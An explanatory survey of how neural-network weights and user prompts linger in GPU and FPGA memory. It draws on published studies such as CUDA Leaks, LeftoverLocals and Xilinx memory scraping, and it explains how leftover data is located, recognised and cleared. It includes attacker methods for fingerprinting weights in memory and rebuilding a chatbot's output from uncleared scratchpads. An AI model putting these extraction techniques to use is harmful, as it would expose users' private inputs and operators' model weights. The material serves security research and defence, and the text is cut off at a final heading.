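# Leftover data in the memory of AI accelerators: how neural network weights and user inputs leak, and how memory is cleared

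## What accelerator memories hold and why it can outlast its use

An AI accelerator is a chip built or configured to run neural networks fast. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Others are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure with software, or chips designed only for AI. While an accelerator runs, its memories hold data that someone may want to keep private. This data includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and users' questions, documents and photographs, along with the intermediate results the chip computes from them.

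Leftover data is information that stays readable in memory after its owner has finished with it. A related term, data remanence, refers to the physical persistence of stored data after someone has cut the power or tried to erase it. An attacker reads leftover data directly, whereas in a side-channel attack they infer data still in use from clues such as timing or power draw.

The problem predates today's language models. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) showed that a program using only standard instructions in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, could read data another program had left on an NVIDIA GPU. Since then, renting GPUs has become common. A tenant (a customer, user or program that temporarily uses shared hardware) may have a whole GPU for a month, or a few megabytes of its memory for a second, before another tenant gets it.

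### One request, step by step

A language model with 7 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 14 GB. When the operator starts the model, the host computer (the ordinary machine to which the accelerator is attached) reads the weights from disk and copies them into device memory, the accelerator's large main memory. In a data centre, device memory is usually DRAM on the chip package. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has 80 GB of it (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*), and the newer Rubin has 288 GB, according to *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Tom's Hardware). The GPU in a phone typically has no memory of its own and uses part of the phone's.

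Larger models do not fit on one chip. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that GLM 5.2, a large open model, takes 705 GB, or 421 GB after compression. Split over eight GPUs, the model takes about 88 GB on each, or 53 GB if compressed, so an attacker who copies one GPU's device memory gets an eighth of the model. The weights stay in memory between requests for as long as the service runs.

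A user's prompt first reaches the host, where software splits it into tokens, fragments of roughly four characters of English, and converts each token to a number. The host program then reserves device memory and copies the numbers into it. The original stays in the host's memory, so the prompt now exists in at least two places, and clearing the GPU's memory does not erase the host's copy.

The GPU then starts the arithmetic, which is mostly multiplication of large matrices. Device memory is too slow to supply the arithmetic units directly, so a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) copies one rectangular tile of the weights and one of the input into a scratchpad, a small, fast on-chip memory that the program manages. NVIDIA calls this shared memory, and other vendors call it local memory. An NVIDIA GPU has many processing units called streaming multiprocessors, each with its own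 scratchpad. NVIDIA's *Compute Capabilities* lists a maximum scratchpad size of 64 to 328 KB, depending on the chip generation. A tile of 128 by 128 weights takes 32 KB.

Each thread of the kernel loads single values from the scratchpad into registers, the fastest storage. A register holds only 4 bytes, but every multiprocessor in NVIDIA's list has 65,536 of them, or 256 KB, which on most generations is more than the scratchpad. With the same number per multiprocessor, the 224 multiprocessors of a Rubin GPU would have 56 MB of registers. If a kernel needs more registers than the chip can supply, the compiler "spills" the excess into device memory, as Di Pietro and colleagues explain, so a value that the programmer thought was in a register may be in DRAM.

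Data stays in these on-chip memories only briefly while a model runs. A model of this simple kind reads all its weights once to produce each token. An H100 can move 3.35 TB per second, so reading 14 GB of weights takes about 4 milliseconds, and in that time new tiles repeatedly overwrite old ones. After the last kernel, only a small sample of the most recent work remains. Device memory holds nearly everything, and keeps much of it for a long time.

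The largest deposit that a user leaves there is the KV cache. In each layer of the model, every token gets a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens consult to find out which earlier tokens matter and what to take from them. The server stores these lists so as not to recompute them for each new word. Their size follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

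The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the count of numbers in each key or value. With 32 layers, 32 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token (about four characters of text) takes up 524,288 bytes, or 512 KiB.

Those are the dimensions of the original LLaMA 7B, and *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026) tested the formula on a 16 GB card. The cache was exactly the predicted size, reaching 8 GiB at 16,000 tokens, and the card ran out of memory at 32,000. In later models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the cache to 128 KiB per token in Mistral 7B and 56 KiB in Qwen2.5-7B. Long prompts offset this reduction. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives a cache size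 of 42 GB for a single 128,000-token sequence in Llama-3-70B, whose weights take 140 GB.

Ordinary operation also makes stray copies. The software library that Kannekanti and colleagues used lengthens the cache by copying all of it to a new location at every step, and it can do so without clearing the old location. Intermediate results also take up memory. With Qwen2.5 at 64,000 tokens, peak memory use above the weights was 4.6 GiB, of which the cache accounted for 3.5 GiB.

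Large services manage the cache more tightly by dividing it into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and assigning these to requests from a common pool. At Cloudflare, hundreds of requests read and write pages of one physical cache. When the pool runs low, vLLM's serving program can drop a request's cache and recompute it later or move blocks to the host's memory, according to vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026). Some systems also move the cache to solid-state drives, and many keep the cache for a common opening, such as a standard set of instructions, to reuse in later requests. Traces of the prompt may therefore remain in device memory, in the host's memory and on a drive after the user has received the answer.

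### How a cell stores a bit

Device memory and the host's main memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as the presence or absence of electric charge in a capacitor. One transistor per cell controls access to the capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, a process called refresh.

Scratchpads, registers and caches use SRAM. An SRAM cell typically has six transistors, four of which form a loop of two switches that keep each other in opposite states. The loop holds its state without refresh as long as it has power. SRAM is faster than DRAM but takes up far more room per bit, so chips have megabytes of SRAM and gigabytes of DRAM.

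A non-volatile memory cell keeps its data without power. Flash memory, used in solid-state drives, traps electrons behind an insulator inside a transistor. A memristor, which some accelerator designs use to hold weights, stores a number as its electrical resistance.

None of these types of memory cell has an "empty" state. A cell always reads as some value, and the only way to remove that value deliberately is to overwrite it.

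### Why the data is still there

The most common reason data stays in memory after use is that nothing has overwritten it. When software releases memory, it marks the addresses as free but does not erase the data stored there.

Operating systems dealt with this long ago for main memory. They allocate memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and a page that one program gives up eventually goes to another, perhaps one that belongs to a different user. If the page kept its old contents, any program could collect passwords and letters by asking for memory and reading it before writing to it. So the operating system fills the page with zeros before the new owner can see it. It need not do so at the moment of release (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016, *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*), so the old data can stay in main memory for some time.

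Early GPU drivers did not guarantee that memory would be cleared before another program received it. The operating system does not manage the memory of a separate GPU. Di Pietro and colleagues observe that once a program has copied its data there, only the driver, the vendor's software that operates the card, controls access to it. NVIDIA's driver was closed, so outsiders could not inspect it as they could an operating system's isolation code, and no official documentation said whether released memory was cleared. The researchers could only hypothesize that manufacturers left memory uncleared because they sold their cards on speed, and clearing memory after each kernel would have slowed them. That is plausible for a product whose buyers compared benchmark times, but it does not fully explain the choice, because protecting one tenant from another requires clearing memory only when it changes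 hands, which happens far less often than a kernel finishes.

The same problem can occur within a model server. The server typically reserves a large stretch of device memory when it starts and allocates blocks of it to requests itself. The operating system and the driver treat the server as one program, so they cannot detect when memory passes from one customer to another. Even a driver that reliably zeroes memory between programs does not clear it then. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), a German trade report on a leak at Cloudflare, notes that such servers overwrite cache pages without clearing them between requests, as is usual for speed.

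Data can also survive for a while after memory loses power. The charge in a DRAM capacitor takes time to drain, and takes longer in the cold. SRAM can keep its contents briefly too. In a cold boot attack, someone cuts the power or forces a restart, then reads the memory before the data fades.

The last cause is the memory cell itself. Non-volatile cells keep data for years by design. Ordinary SRAM cells may age over long service, because a transistor that holds the same voltage for long periods slowly changes its switching behaviour, an effect called bias temperature instability (BTI). This change can reveal the value that the cell used to hold.

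These causes need different remedies. Zeroing memory (overwriting it with zeros) removes data that remains only because nobody cleared it. If this happens before the power goes off, it also leaves nothing for a cold boot attack to recover. Zeroing does not reverse transistor aging. Leaving the power off for a long time erases DRAM and SRAM but not a flash drive.

### Who could read leftovers, and what for

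Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying, sell it, remove its safeguards by further training, or study it for inputs that make it fail. User inputs can include source code, contracts, medical histories and passwords. Weights stay the same from day to day, so an attacker can assemble them from many partial readings, although a few scattered fragments are of little use. A prompt passes through memory once, but a single sentence of it may be enough to expose sensitive information.

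The easiest attack to set up uses a program that shares the chip. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker has only an unprivileged account on the same machine and access to the GPU's normal programming interface. On a personal computer or phone, any installed application could be the attacker. It might recover images or chat text that another application has just processed, or the weights of a model that a developer shipped in a product and hoped to keep secret. On servers, the risk depends largely on how the operator divides the GPU. Wang and Oswald note that NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service does not fully separate address spaces and is unsuitable for tenants who distrust each other. Another NVIDIA sharing method, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each tenant its own share of the compute cores, memory and cache.

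In the cloud arrangement that Zhou and colleagues describe, each virtual machine has a GPU to itself, so two tenants never use the same card at the same time. When a tenant shuts the virtual machine down, the physical server stays on, the card keeps its power and its contents, and the provider assigns it to another tenant. Unless someone clears the card first, the new tenant could find a complete private model in device memory, along with the last users' KV cache. The new tenant ordinarily cannot choose whose card they get.

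Another user of the same model service has still less access, since they can't run code on the GPU and can only send prompts and read answers. Yet between 27 August and 9 September 2026, answers from the model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's service could include text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in the serving software, and KIberblick gives the number of affected answers as 155. The case also shows that a KV cache can leak text even though it holds only numbers, because the model turned the numbers back into words. An attacker of this sort can get other people's inputs but not the weights, because the service sends out only what the model writes.

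The operator controls the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine into virtual ones) and the building. An operator that runs its own model gains little from leftover data because it already has the weights and handles every prompt. However, data it promised to delete may remain in memory, where a dishonest employee could take it or a court could order the operator to hand it over. An operator could gain more from leftovers when a customer brings a valuable model or confidential records to rented machines. Confidential computing is designed to protect that customer, using hardware to keep a tenant's data from the machine's operator and from other tenants.

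A person who holds the device can cool it, restart it or attach probes to it. A thief or repair technician might do this to get the owner's inputs, while the lawful owner of a car, camera or robot might want the manufacturer's weights.

A buyer of discarded hardware gets access last and can recover the least data. After weeks without power, the DRAM and SRAM have lost their contents, so data can remain only in unwiped drives, non-volatile cells and the physical changes that ageing leaves in memory cells. Drives could hold weights or prompts. The changes from ageing, if they reveal anything, should reveal weights more readily, because they reflect values that stayed in the same cells for a long time, and prompts rarely do.

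## Data left in the main memory of GPUs and FPGA boards

Device memory is the first place to look for leftover data on a shared accelerator. If the driver does not clear it, a program can search it using only ordinary requests. For example, one program reserves 1 GB, copies its data in, runs its kernels and ends. When a second program asks for 1 GB, the driver may give it the same memory cells. If the second program copies their contents to the host before writing to them, it gets the first program's data.

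The second program breaks no access rule, because it reads only memory that the driver has assigned to it. Memory protection checks which program owns an address now, so it doesn't stop that program from reading data the previous owner left there.

Even before researchers looked at device memory, NVIDIA's software exposed leftover data in pinned memory, which is host memory that stays at a fixed place so that the GPU can reach it directly. The Linux drivers for version 3.2 of the CUDA toolkit handed out pinned memory without initialising it, and local users could find fragments of other people's files there. *CVE-2011-0636*, Exploit Intel's copy of an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes the fault.

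### The first tests

Di Pietro and colleagues tried the same thing in the device memory of two NVIDIA cards: a Tesla C2050 with 5 GB, made for scientific computing, and a GeForce GT 640 with 2 GB, a consumer card of the following generation. Their first program reserved four blocks of 64 KB, filled two with a known series of numbers, ran a kernel that copied these into the other two, and ended. The second program reserved four blocks of the same size without filling any of them, ran the same kernel, and copied two blocks back to the host. These two blocks contained exactly the numbers the first program had written. When the second program reserved a different amount of memory, it recovered only some of the numbers.

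The size mattered because the driver chose addresses predictably. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Patterson in which repeated memory requests kept returning the same addresses, and leftover data was still readable after a change of user or login session.

A test with planted numbers on a quiet machine can show that the fault exists, but it doesn't measure how often real data could be recovered. Di Pietro and colleagues therefore attacked a published program that encrypts data on the GPU. The program repeatedly encrypted 4 KB of the *Divine Comedy* while the attacking program repeatedly reserved all the memory it could get and searched it. On average, 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla found either the whole plaintext or part of the key. These rates measure only how often the data was present, because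 the attacking program knew what text and key to look for. An attacker without that knowledge would also have to recognise the data, but could feasibly do so for keys, since a good key looks more random than most other data in memory.

Only one program at a time could use these GPUs, so an attacker saw only the final state of the previous program's memory. After encryption, that memory still held the plaintext as well as the ciphertext, because the two were in separate blocks and nothing had overwritten the plaintext. A neural network's weights and inputs would also remain after it finishes, because they are stored in different blocks from the output.

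The researchers also found a way to read device memory without requesting it through the driver. An attacker can force the compiler to spill registers into device memory by declaring far more registers than the chip has. On the GeForce, some of the memory used for the spilled registers belonged to another program that was still running. When the attacker declared 32 KB of registers and the victim held 32 MB of memory, two runs exposed 64 KB. Further runs exposed other locations, about 32,000 after 1,000 runs and 320,000 after 10,000. The attacker could not change this memory. When the researchers tried to overwrite a victim's data, the GPU ignored the writes and the victim's results were all correct.

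This leak was more serious than one from leftover data because the victim had not yet released its memory, so clearing memory on release would not have prevented it. Di Pietro and colleagues attributed it to a probable bug in the driver's isolation code, which only NVIDIA could fix. They could not reproduce the leak on the Tesla. To prevent ordinary leftovers, they proposed that NVIDIA's software zero device memory before giving it to the next program.

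### Reboots, resets and virtual machines

*Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, 2014) tested whether restarting a machine, or giving each cloud customer a separate virtual one, prevents leaks of data left in GPU memory. One program wrote recognisable strings into the memory and then released that memory, and a second program later searched for them. In between, the researchers changed the user, restarted the operating system without cutting the power (a soft reboot), reset the GPU, replaced one virtual machine with another, or switched the power off and on.

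The outcome depended on the error correction setting, which is unrelated to privacy. Error correction stores check bits with the data so that the hardware can repair a bit that flips by accident. Some of NVIDIA's professional cards offered it, and it used 12.5% of the memory.

| What happened between writing and searching | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Change of user | Strings readable | Readable only if the driver had stayed loaded |
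| Soft reboot | Strings readable | Not readable |
| GPU reset | Strings readable | Not readable |
| New virtual machine | Strings readable | Not readable |
| Power off and on | Not readable | Not readable |

With error correction on, the driver cleared the memory each time it loaded, presumably because check bits are useful only if they agree with the data, and the simplest way to make them agree after a restart is to write to every cell. The same driver cleared nothing with error correction off, so Maurice and colleagues conclude that the clearing was a side effect of error correction. Linux normally unloaded the driver when no program was using the GPU, but an option called persistence mode kept it loaded to save time. In that mode, the driver did not clear the memory between users, even with error correction on.

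The virtual machine result is the most serious for cloud customers. The researchers started a virtual machine, wrote their strings to the card's memory, destroyed the machine and started another. With error correction off, the new machine could read the strings under both hypervisors they tried, Xen and KVM. The hypervisors isolated the two machines in every other respect, but gave the card to the second machine without clearing its memory.

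Amazon's rented GPUs were probably safe because error correction was on and persistence mode was off by default. A customer who switched error correction off to gain memory would have lost that protection without warning. Maurice and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish machine images with error correction off and wait for victims to use them. They did not try this because they would have had to rent many machines with no assurance of getting a victim's card. They found no leak from one Amazon customer to another. Amazon's security team told them that it was already dealing with the problem before handing a machine to a new customer, but did not explain how.

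An administrator could read even more, because the cards offered a 1 MB window onto their physical memory. By moving this window, the researchers copied all of the memory, including areas the driver would not have assigned to them. They used this method to test an obvious defence, a program that reserves as much device memory as it can and overwrites it. Some old data remained because free memory had become fragmented and the program had not received all of it. Inside a virtual machine, the window returned only meaningless values because the hypervisor controlled its settings.

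In *Data Remanence and Digital Forensic Investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*, Bellekens, Paul and colleagues (2015) studied leftover GPU data from the perspective of criminal investigation. According to Mittal and colleagues, Bellekens's team found data left on server, consumer and mobile GPUs, and resetting the GPU did not remove it. This agrees with what Maurice and colleagues saw when error correction was off.

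### Pictures from ordinary applications

All these researchers searched for data they had planted or already knew, whereas a real attacker gets gigabytes of unlabeled data. According to Mittal and colleagues, Lee and others judged in 2014 that it was infeasible to rebuild the web pages that browsers had left in GPU memory, because the hardware stored them in a rearranged form, so they compared the leftovers with those of known pages. They could identify most of the pages a victim had visited if they had collected the known pages' leftovers on the same GPU, but only from a list drawn up beforehand.

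Zhou and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker could recover pictures from data left in GPU memory. The rearrangement of the data in memory did not prevent this, because the hardware reversed it when a program read the memory through the normal programming interface. Their program first filled the free device memory with bytes of value 255, so that any other value must have been written later. It then monitored the amount of free memory. When that amount suddenly increased, an application had released some memory, and the program immediately copied it.

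To find pictures in the copy, they split it into 4 KB blocks, threw away those that contained only the filler or only zeros, and joined any remaining blocks that were next to each other. A pixel normally takes four bytes, for red, green, blue and transparency. The transparency byte is almost always 0 or 255, so a block in which every fourth byte often has one of these values probably holds a picture.

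The memory did not record how wide a picture was, and without the width the pixels are just one long line. Suppose the picture is *m* pixels wide and *s* stray pixels come before it. The pixel in row *i* and column *j* then sits at position

s + i × m + j

in the line. Neighbouring rows of a photograph look much alike, so the line nearly repeats itself every *m* pixels. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies, turns such repetition into evenly spaced peaks. Zhou and colleagues applied a second transform to the result of the first to measure the spacing, and read off *m*. To find the starting point they looked for two adjacent columns that differed sharply. These had to be the picture's right and left edges, which a wrong start had pushed together in the middle of the frame.

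The method recovered all 29 photographs in a standard test set, even after the researchers had shrunk them to the size of an icon. It recovered 23 of the 29 when the researchers had added so much noise that a person could barely make out the pictures. When the victim and the attacker used separate virtual machines one after the other, it recovered 25 in full and two in part. The switch between machines gave other software time to overwrite some of the memory.

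The researchers recovered 113 images when Google Chrome was showing a Gmail inbox. These included a browser tab with the user's email address and pieces of the inbox with senders and the beginnings of messages. Software that detects text and faces narrowed the set to 31 images worth examining. From online banking pages, the researchers recovered an account balance, a credit card number and transaction details. Adobe Reader left lines of text and parts of figures, some from pages that were not on the screen at the time. The photo editor GIMP left nearly complete pictures when the user had switched on GPU acceleration and applied certain filters. Matlab, a program for scientific computing, left large fragments, which came out flipped along the diagonal because Matlab stores pictures column by column. The researchers ran Matlab on an NVIDIA card and the other three programs on AMD hardware,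 so the fault was not limited to one vendor.

### Recognising weights and prompts

None of these GPU experiments recovered a neural network. Recovering one requires clues other than repetition, because neighbouring rows of a weight matrix, unlike those of a photograph, do not generally resemble each other.

The number format is a better clue. Many models store their weights as bfloat16, a two-byte format with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven fraction bits *f*:

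value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

Trained weights cluster around zero. In a layer whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, a realistic value for a language model, about 98% of the weights lie between 0.0005 and 0.125 in absolute value. For these weights, the byte that holds the sign and the top seven exponent bits can take only eight values, which would account for about 3% of bytes in random or encrypted data. An attacker can therefore tell where such weights begin and end by counting byte values at every second position. Weights compressed to 4 bits give a weaker signal, although their scale factors usually remain in a longer format and can reveal them.

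Like weights, intermediate results and the KV cache consist of floating-point numbers, so a byte count alone may not distinguish them from weights. Comparing two copies of the memory taken at different times would help, since weights stay the same from one request to the next.

Prompts are easier to spot, whether they are stored as text or as token numbers. Text in a common encoding uses a narrow range of byte values. Token numbers are whole numbers smaller than the model's vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and four bytes per token number, the highest byte is always 0 and the next is 0 or 1. Anyone with the model's public tokenizer can turn these numbers back into words.

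To use recovered weights, an attacker has to know which layer each stretch belongs to and how to cut it into rows. Anyone can look this up for a public architecture. In LLaMA 7B, each attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and takes up 32 MiB at two bytes per weight, while each of the larger feed-forward matrices takes up 86 MiB. If the victim has fine-tuned a public model, meaning that they trained it a little further on their own data, the private weights usually differ only slightly from the published ones. The attacker can then compare each recovered piece with the public file to see where it belongs.

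This also helps when pieces come back in the wrong order. GPUs manage memory in pages, often of 2 MiB, and a second program may not receive the first one's pages in their original order. At that page size, a 14 GB model would arrive in about 6,700 pieces. The attacker can place each piece independently of the others by comparing it with a related public model.

An attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture must work out how the recovered weights fit together. Even a complete matrix of 16,777,216 weights could have any of 25 shapes, such as 4,096 by 4,096 or 2,048 by 8,192, counting only dimensions that are powers of two. The attacker must also determine the order of the layers and the operations between them. Other leftover data may reveal these details. According to Mittal and colleagues, Lee and others found that device memory could also contain a program's kernel code and the arguments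 passed to its kernels. Such arguments commonly include matrix dimensions. Still, a company that has adapted an open model is much more exposed to this kind of theft than one whose design is secret.

### FPGA boards

Researchers have identified a neural network from leftover memory on FPGA boards and recovered its input. Madabhushi, Kundu and Holcomb (2024), in *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs*, used a ZCU104, a development board from Xilinx (now part of AMD) that combines ordinary processor cores with programmable circuits. The board runs a version of Linux built with Xilinx's PetaLinux tool.

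The victim ran ResNet-50, an image classifier from Xilinx's library of ready-made models. The attacker, logged in as a different user, ran Xilinx's debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. An ordinary Linux system lets only its administrator see where a process's data sits in physical memory, but the debugger let the attacker see it too. The attacker noted the locations while the victim's program was running, waited for it to end, and then read that memory, which PetaLinux had not cleared.

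The recovered data contained the model's name as plain text in file and library names. To find the input image, the researchers had earlier run the same public model on an image filled with a marker value and noted the marker's offset in memory. The layout did not change between runs, so the victim's image was at the same offset. In the main demonstration, they had overwritten part of the victim's image with a canary value, and they found it where they expected. Madabhushi and colleagues list weights among the things their method reveals, but in their results they recover only the model's name and input, and a public model's weights would not have been secret anyway.

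The experiment is stronger evidence that the memory was not cleared than that one ordinary user could read another's data. The researchers' published terminal output shows the prompt that Linux conventionally gives an administrator, and administrators can read physical memory on many systems. The researchers repeated the attack on a second development board, the ZCU102. They did not try it on a cloud service, but they point out that Amazon and Alibaba rent out FPGAs of the same family.

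The researchers name three faults: the debugger's unrestricted access to the memory maps, the failure to clear memory when a process ends, and the fixed memory layout. Correcting any one of them would have hindered the attack, but only clearing the memory removes the data. They warn that fast methods, which wipe one continuous stretch of memory, could destroy data another tenant is still using on a shared board, because each tenant's memory may be scattered among the others'. The researchers reported the attack to AMD in July 2023, and AMD acknowledged in August that it was valid.

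Xilinx boards also have a hardware memory protection unit, which blocks any processor or circuit not listed as allowed to access a given range of addresses. In *Resurrection Attack*, Madabhushi, Mummidi and colleagues (2024) tested whether this unit protects leftover data, using one group of processor cores on a ZCU102 as the victim and another as the attacker. The unit blocked all the attacker's attempts to read the victim's memory while the victim was running under protection. After the victim had finished, the attacker could read its data both when the researchers switched the protection off and when they left it on but had the system reassign the protected range to the attacker.

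In the second arrangement, the guard worked as designed, but after the reassignment it protected the attacker's access to the victim's old data. The victim had written only marker values, so this experiment recovered no model or image. Madabhushi and colleagues propose clearing a protected range whenever its owner's process ends. This would make the board slower to switch tasks, which they suspect is why Xilinx left it out.

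### What current drivers guarantee

The clearest recent evidence on GPUs is a flaw in AMD's Linux drivers. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* states that the drivers did not clear device memory sufficiently, and that a malicious process could read what another had left on the same GPU. The attacker needed only an ordinary account. The flaw became public on 2 March 2025 and has a severity of 6.5 out of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), a listing by Spain's cybersecurity institute. Zhou and colleagues had recovered inboxes from AMD cards almost nine years earlier.

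Linux has included a fix since version 6.10. AMD also distributes its own driver package, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-36353* gives 25.10.1 as the corrected release. The record lists 29 affected products, from laptop processors with built-in graphics to the Radeon PRO V520 and V620, which AMD made for cloud servers. It gives no corrected release for those two cards, only an instruction to contact AMD. It lists no known use of the flaw by attackers.

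A fix in a new version of Linux does not reach every machine, because companies often stay on an older version for years and rely on their supplier to add security fixes to it. Rapid7's *Red Hat* (2025), an entry in the security company's database, listed no fixed package for Red Hat's widely used Linux in July 2025, though Red Hat may have issued one since. An operator with AMD cards cannot assume that device memory is clean without checking which driver is installed.

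Public evidence about NVIDIA's ordinary driver is thinner. On a forum for Numba, a tool for writing GPU programs in Python, a user asked *What are the initialised values of numba.cuda.device_array()?* after finding that new arrays always contained zeros. Someone recalled in a reply that NVIDIA's standard allocation function clears memory to prevent leaks between users and processes. If so, NVIDIA has fixed the leak that Di Pietro and colleagues found. But the reply was only a recollection, and the user's test is weak evidence because memory unused since it was last cleared also reads as zero. A proper check would repeat the 2013 and 2014 experiments on current cards, with one process writing a canary to memory and another searching for it.

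Wang and Oswald note that NVIDIA's vGPU, a system for sharing a card among virtual machines, gives each machine its own address space. This keeps tenants out of each other's live data, but as the Xilinx experiment showed, separate address spaces are not enough if memory is reassigned without being cleared.

NVIDIA is more explicit about confidential computing, a mode in which the GPU and the driver agree on secret keys when the driver starts. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide*, if the driver shuts down and the keys are lost, the GPU will not begin a new protected session until it has been reset and scrubbed. A new tenant who starts such a session should therefore find no data from the previous tenant.

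The guide also tells operators to keep persistence mode on, so that the driver does not shut down and lose the keys whenever the GPU is idle. The scrub therefore happens at reset, not each time a program ends. Two programs that one tenant runs in the same session, perhaps for different customers, still depend on whatever clearing the driver does between processes.

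## Data left in a GPU's scratchpad and registers

A driver that clears device memory when a process ends still leaves the scratchpads and registers uncleared. A program keeps its device memory until it releases it, but it holds on-chip memory only while one of its kernels is running, often for less than a millisecond. The next kernel to use that on-chip memory may belong to another user. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) explains that GPUs generally run one kernel to the end before starting another, because kernels are short and interrupting them adds a lot of overhead. When two users run programs at the same time, their kernels take turns, and the same scratchpad can pass between them many times a second before either program ends.

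GPU programming standards do not guarantee that scratchpad contents last from one kernel to the next, so a correct program writes to the scratchpad before reading it. This rule does not require the hardware to erase the old contents. However, Vulkan, one of the standards, requires drivers to uphold the operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that several platforms broke this requirement. The company's researcher Tyler Sorensen found the fault, which is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-4969.

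### The canary test

The researchers used two small programs, a writer and a listener. The writer repeatedly starts a kernel that fills every scratchpad on the GPU with the canary value 123. The listener repeatedly starts a kernel that reserves as much scratchpad as the GPU allows, writes nothing to it, and copies its contents into device memory. The listener's host program then searches the copy for 123. On GPUs that leaked, it found the value even when the two programs belonged to different users of a shared Linux server or ran in separate containers, packages meant to isolate programs that share an operating system.

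Neither program needs special privileges, and the listener's kernel is less than ten lines long. The main difficulty was that the compiler may delete a read of memory that the program has never set, because such a read is "undefined behaviour". The researchers found by trial and error how to write the read so that the compiler kept it.

In a talk on the fault, Sorensen (2024) listed 14 devices from seven vendors. Eight of them leaked:

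- from Apple, an iPhone 12 Pro, a third-generation iPad Air and a MacBook Air with the M2 chip
- from AMD, the Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT cards and the graphics built into a Ryzen 7 5700G processor
- two phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips

The listener never found the canary on an NVIDIA RTX 4070, an Intel mini-computer, three devices with Arm GPUs or a Motorola phone with an Imagination GPU. The Arm devices did return some nonzero values, but Arm's engineers examined them and concluded that they did not come from a leak. Google found the fault on other Imagination GPUs, and Imagination issued a fix. A clean result on one device is therefore weak evidence about a vendor's other devices.

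### Rebuilding a model's answer

To show what this meant for language models, the researchers attacked a chat session on the Radeon RX 7900 XT. The card has 84 compute units, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's multiprocessors, each with a 64 KB scratchpad:

84 × 65,536 bytes = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB

This is the most a listener can copy after any one kernel. The victim was running WizardLM, an open model with 7 billion weights, in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Trail of Bits counted 33 layers and one copy per layer, which gives about 181 MB per query. The model runs all 33 layers for every token, so a long answer would give the listener many times that amount.

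About half of each copy was weights and half was the layer's inputs, so one pass through the model leaked about 80 MB of weights. If the kernel stored each weight in four bytes, that is 20 million weights, or about 0.3% of the model. An attacker could not run the model with so few weights, but could compare them with those of publicly available models, find the match, and download the rest. Trail of Bits assumed that identifying the model this way would be straightforward but did not demonstrate it. The assumption is reasonable because a few thousand consecutive weights are very unlikely to match an unrelated model by chance.

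Listening for longer might not add much to the 0.3%. A kernel leaves behind the last tiles it loaded, so if it processes a matrix in the same order every time, the listener will keep getting the same tiles.

The attacker gets the text from the model's output layer. By the time a model reaches this layer, it has condensed everything it needs for the next token into one list of numbers, *h*. In WizardLM, *h* has 4,096 entries. The output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary, to give every token a score:

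score of token i = W(i,1) × h(1) + W(i,2) × h(2) + … + W(i,4096) × h(4096)

The software then chooses the next token from among those with the highest scores. *W* has 131 million weights, far too many to fit in the scratchpads. But *h* is only 16 KB at four bytes per number, and an efficient kernel keeps all of it in the scratchpad because it needs *h* again for every row of *W*. When the kernel ends, a complete copy of *h* is still there. The attacker already has *W* from the public model, so they can repeat the multiplication and identify the token.

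The listener also has to pick out *h* from the other data it copies. In the researchers' tests, a run of floating-point numbers of the right length with zeros on both sides nearly always came from the output layer. The researchers would have to adjust this pattern for another model or GPU.

The researchers attacked a modified version of llama.cpp. The original kernel for this multiplication kept partial sums in the scratchpad instead of *h*, so they replaced it with their own, which followed the usual practice for fast GPU code. They believed that some extra linear algebra would have given the same result with the original kernel, but they did not try it. The experiment therefore shows what a well-optimised kernel leaks, but not how easily an attacker could have read chats from unmodified llama.cpp.

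Trail of Bits describes the rebuilt text as highly faithful but gives no error rate. Some tokens appeared twice because the listener had run twice before the victim computed its next token. Others were missing because the listener had run too late. When the listener captured other data instead of *h*, it printed a junk token. If it captured *h* with some numbers corrupted, it could print a word close in meaning to the right one. In the published example, it wrongly printed "Facebook" in a text that mentioned companies such as Google and Amazon. An attacker would notice a junk token but could easily miss a plausible wrong word. Similar errors could occur because many chat programs pick at random among the likely tokens, and an attacker can work out the tokens' scores from *h* but not which token the program picked.

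A busy server would be harder to attack than this single chat. If a server processes 64 requests together, the output layer multiplies *W* by 64 lists. At four bytes per number, the lists take 1 MB, more than any single scratchpad on this card can hold, so the listener would get pieces of several users' lists.

### Reading registers

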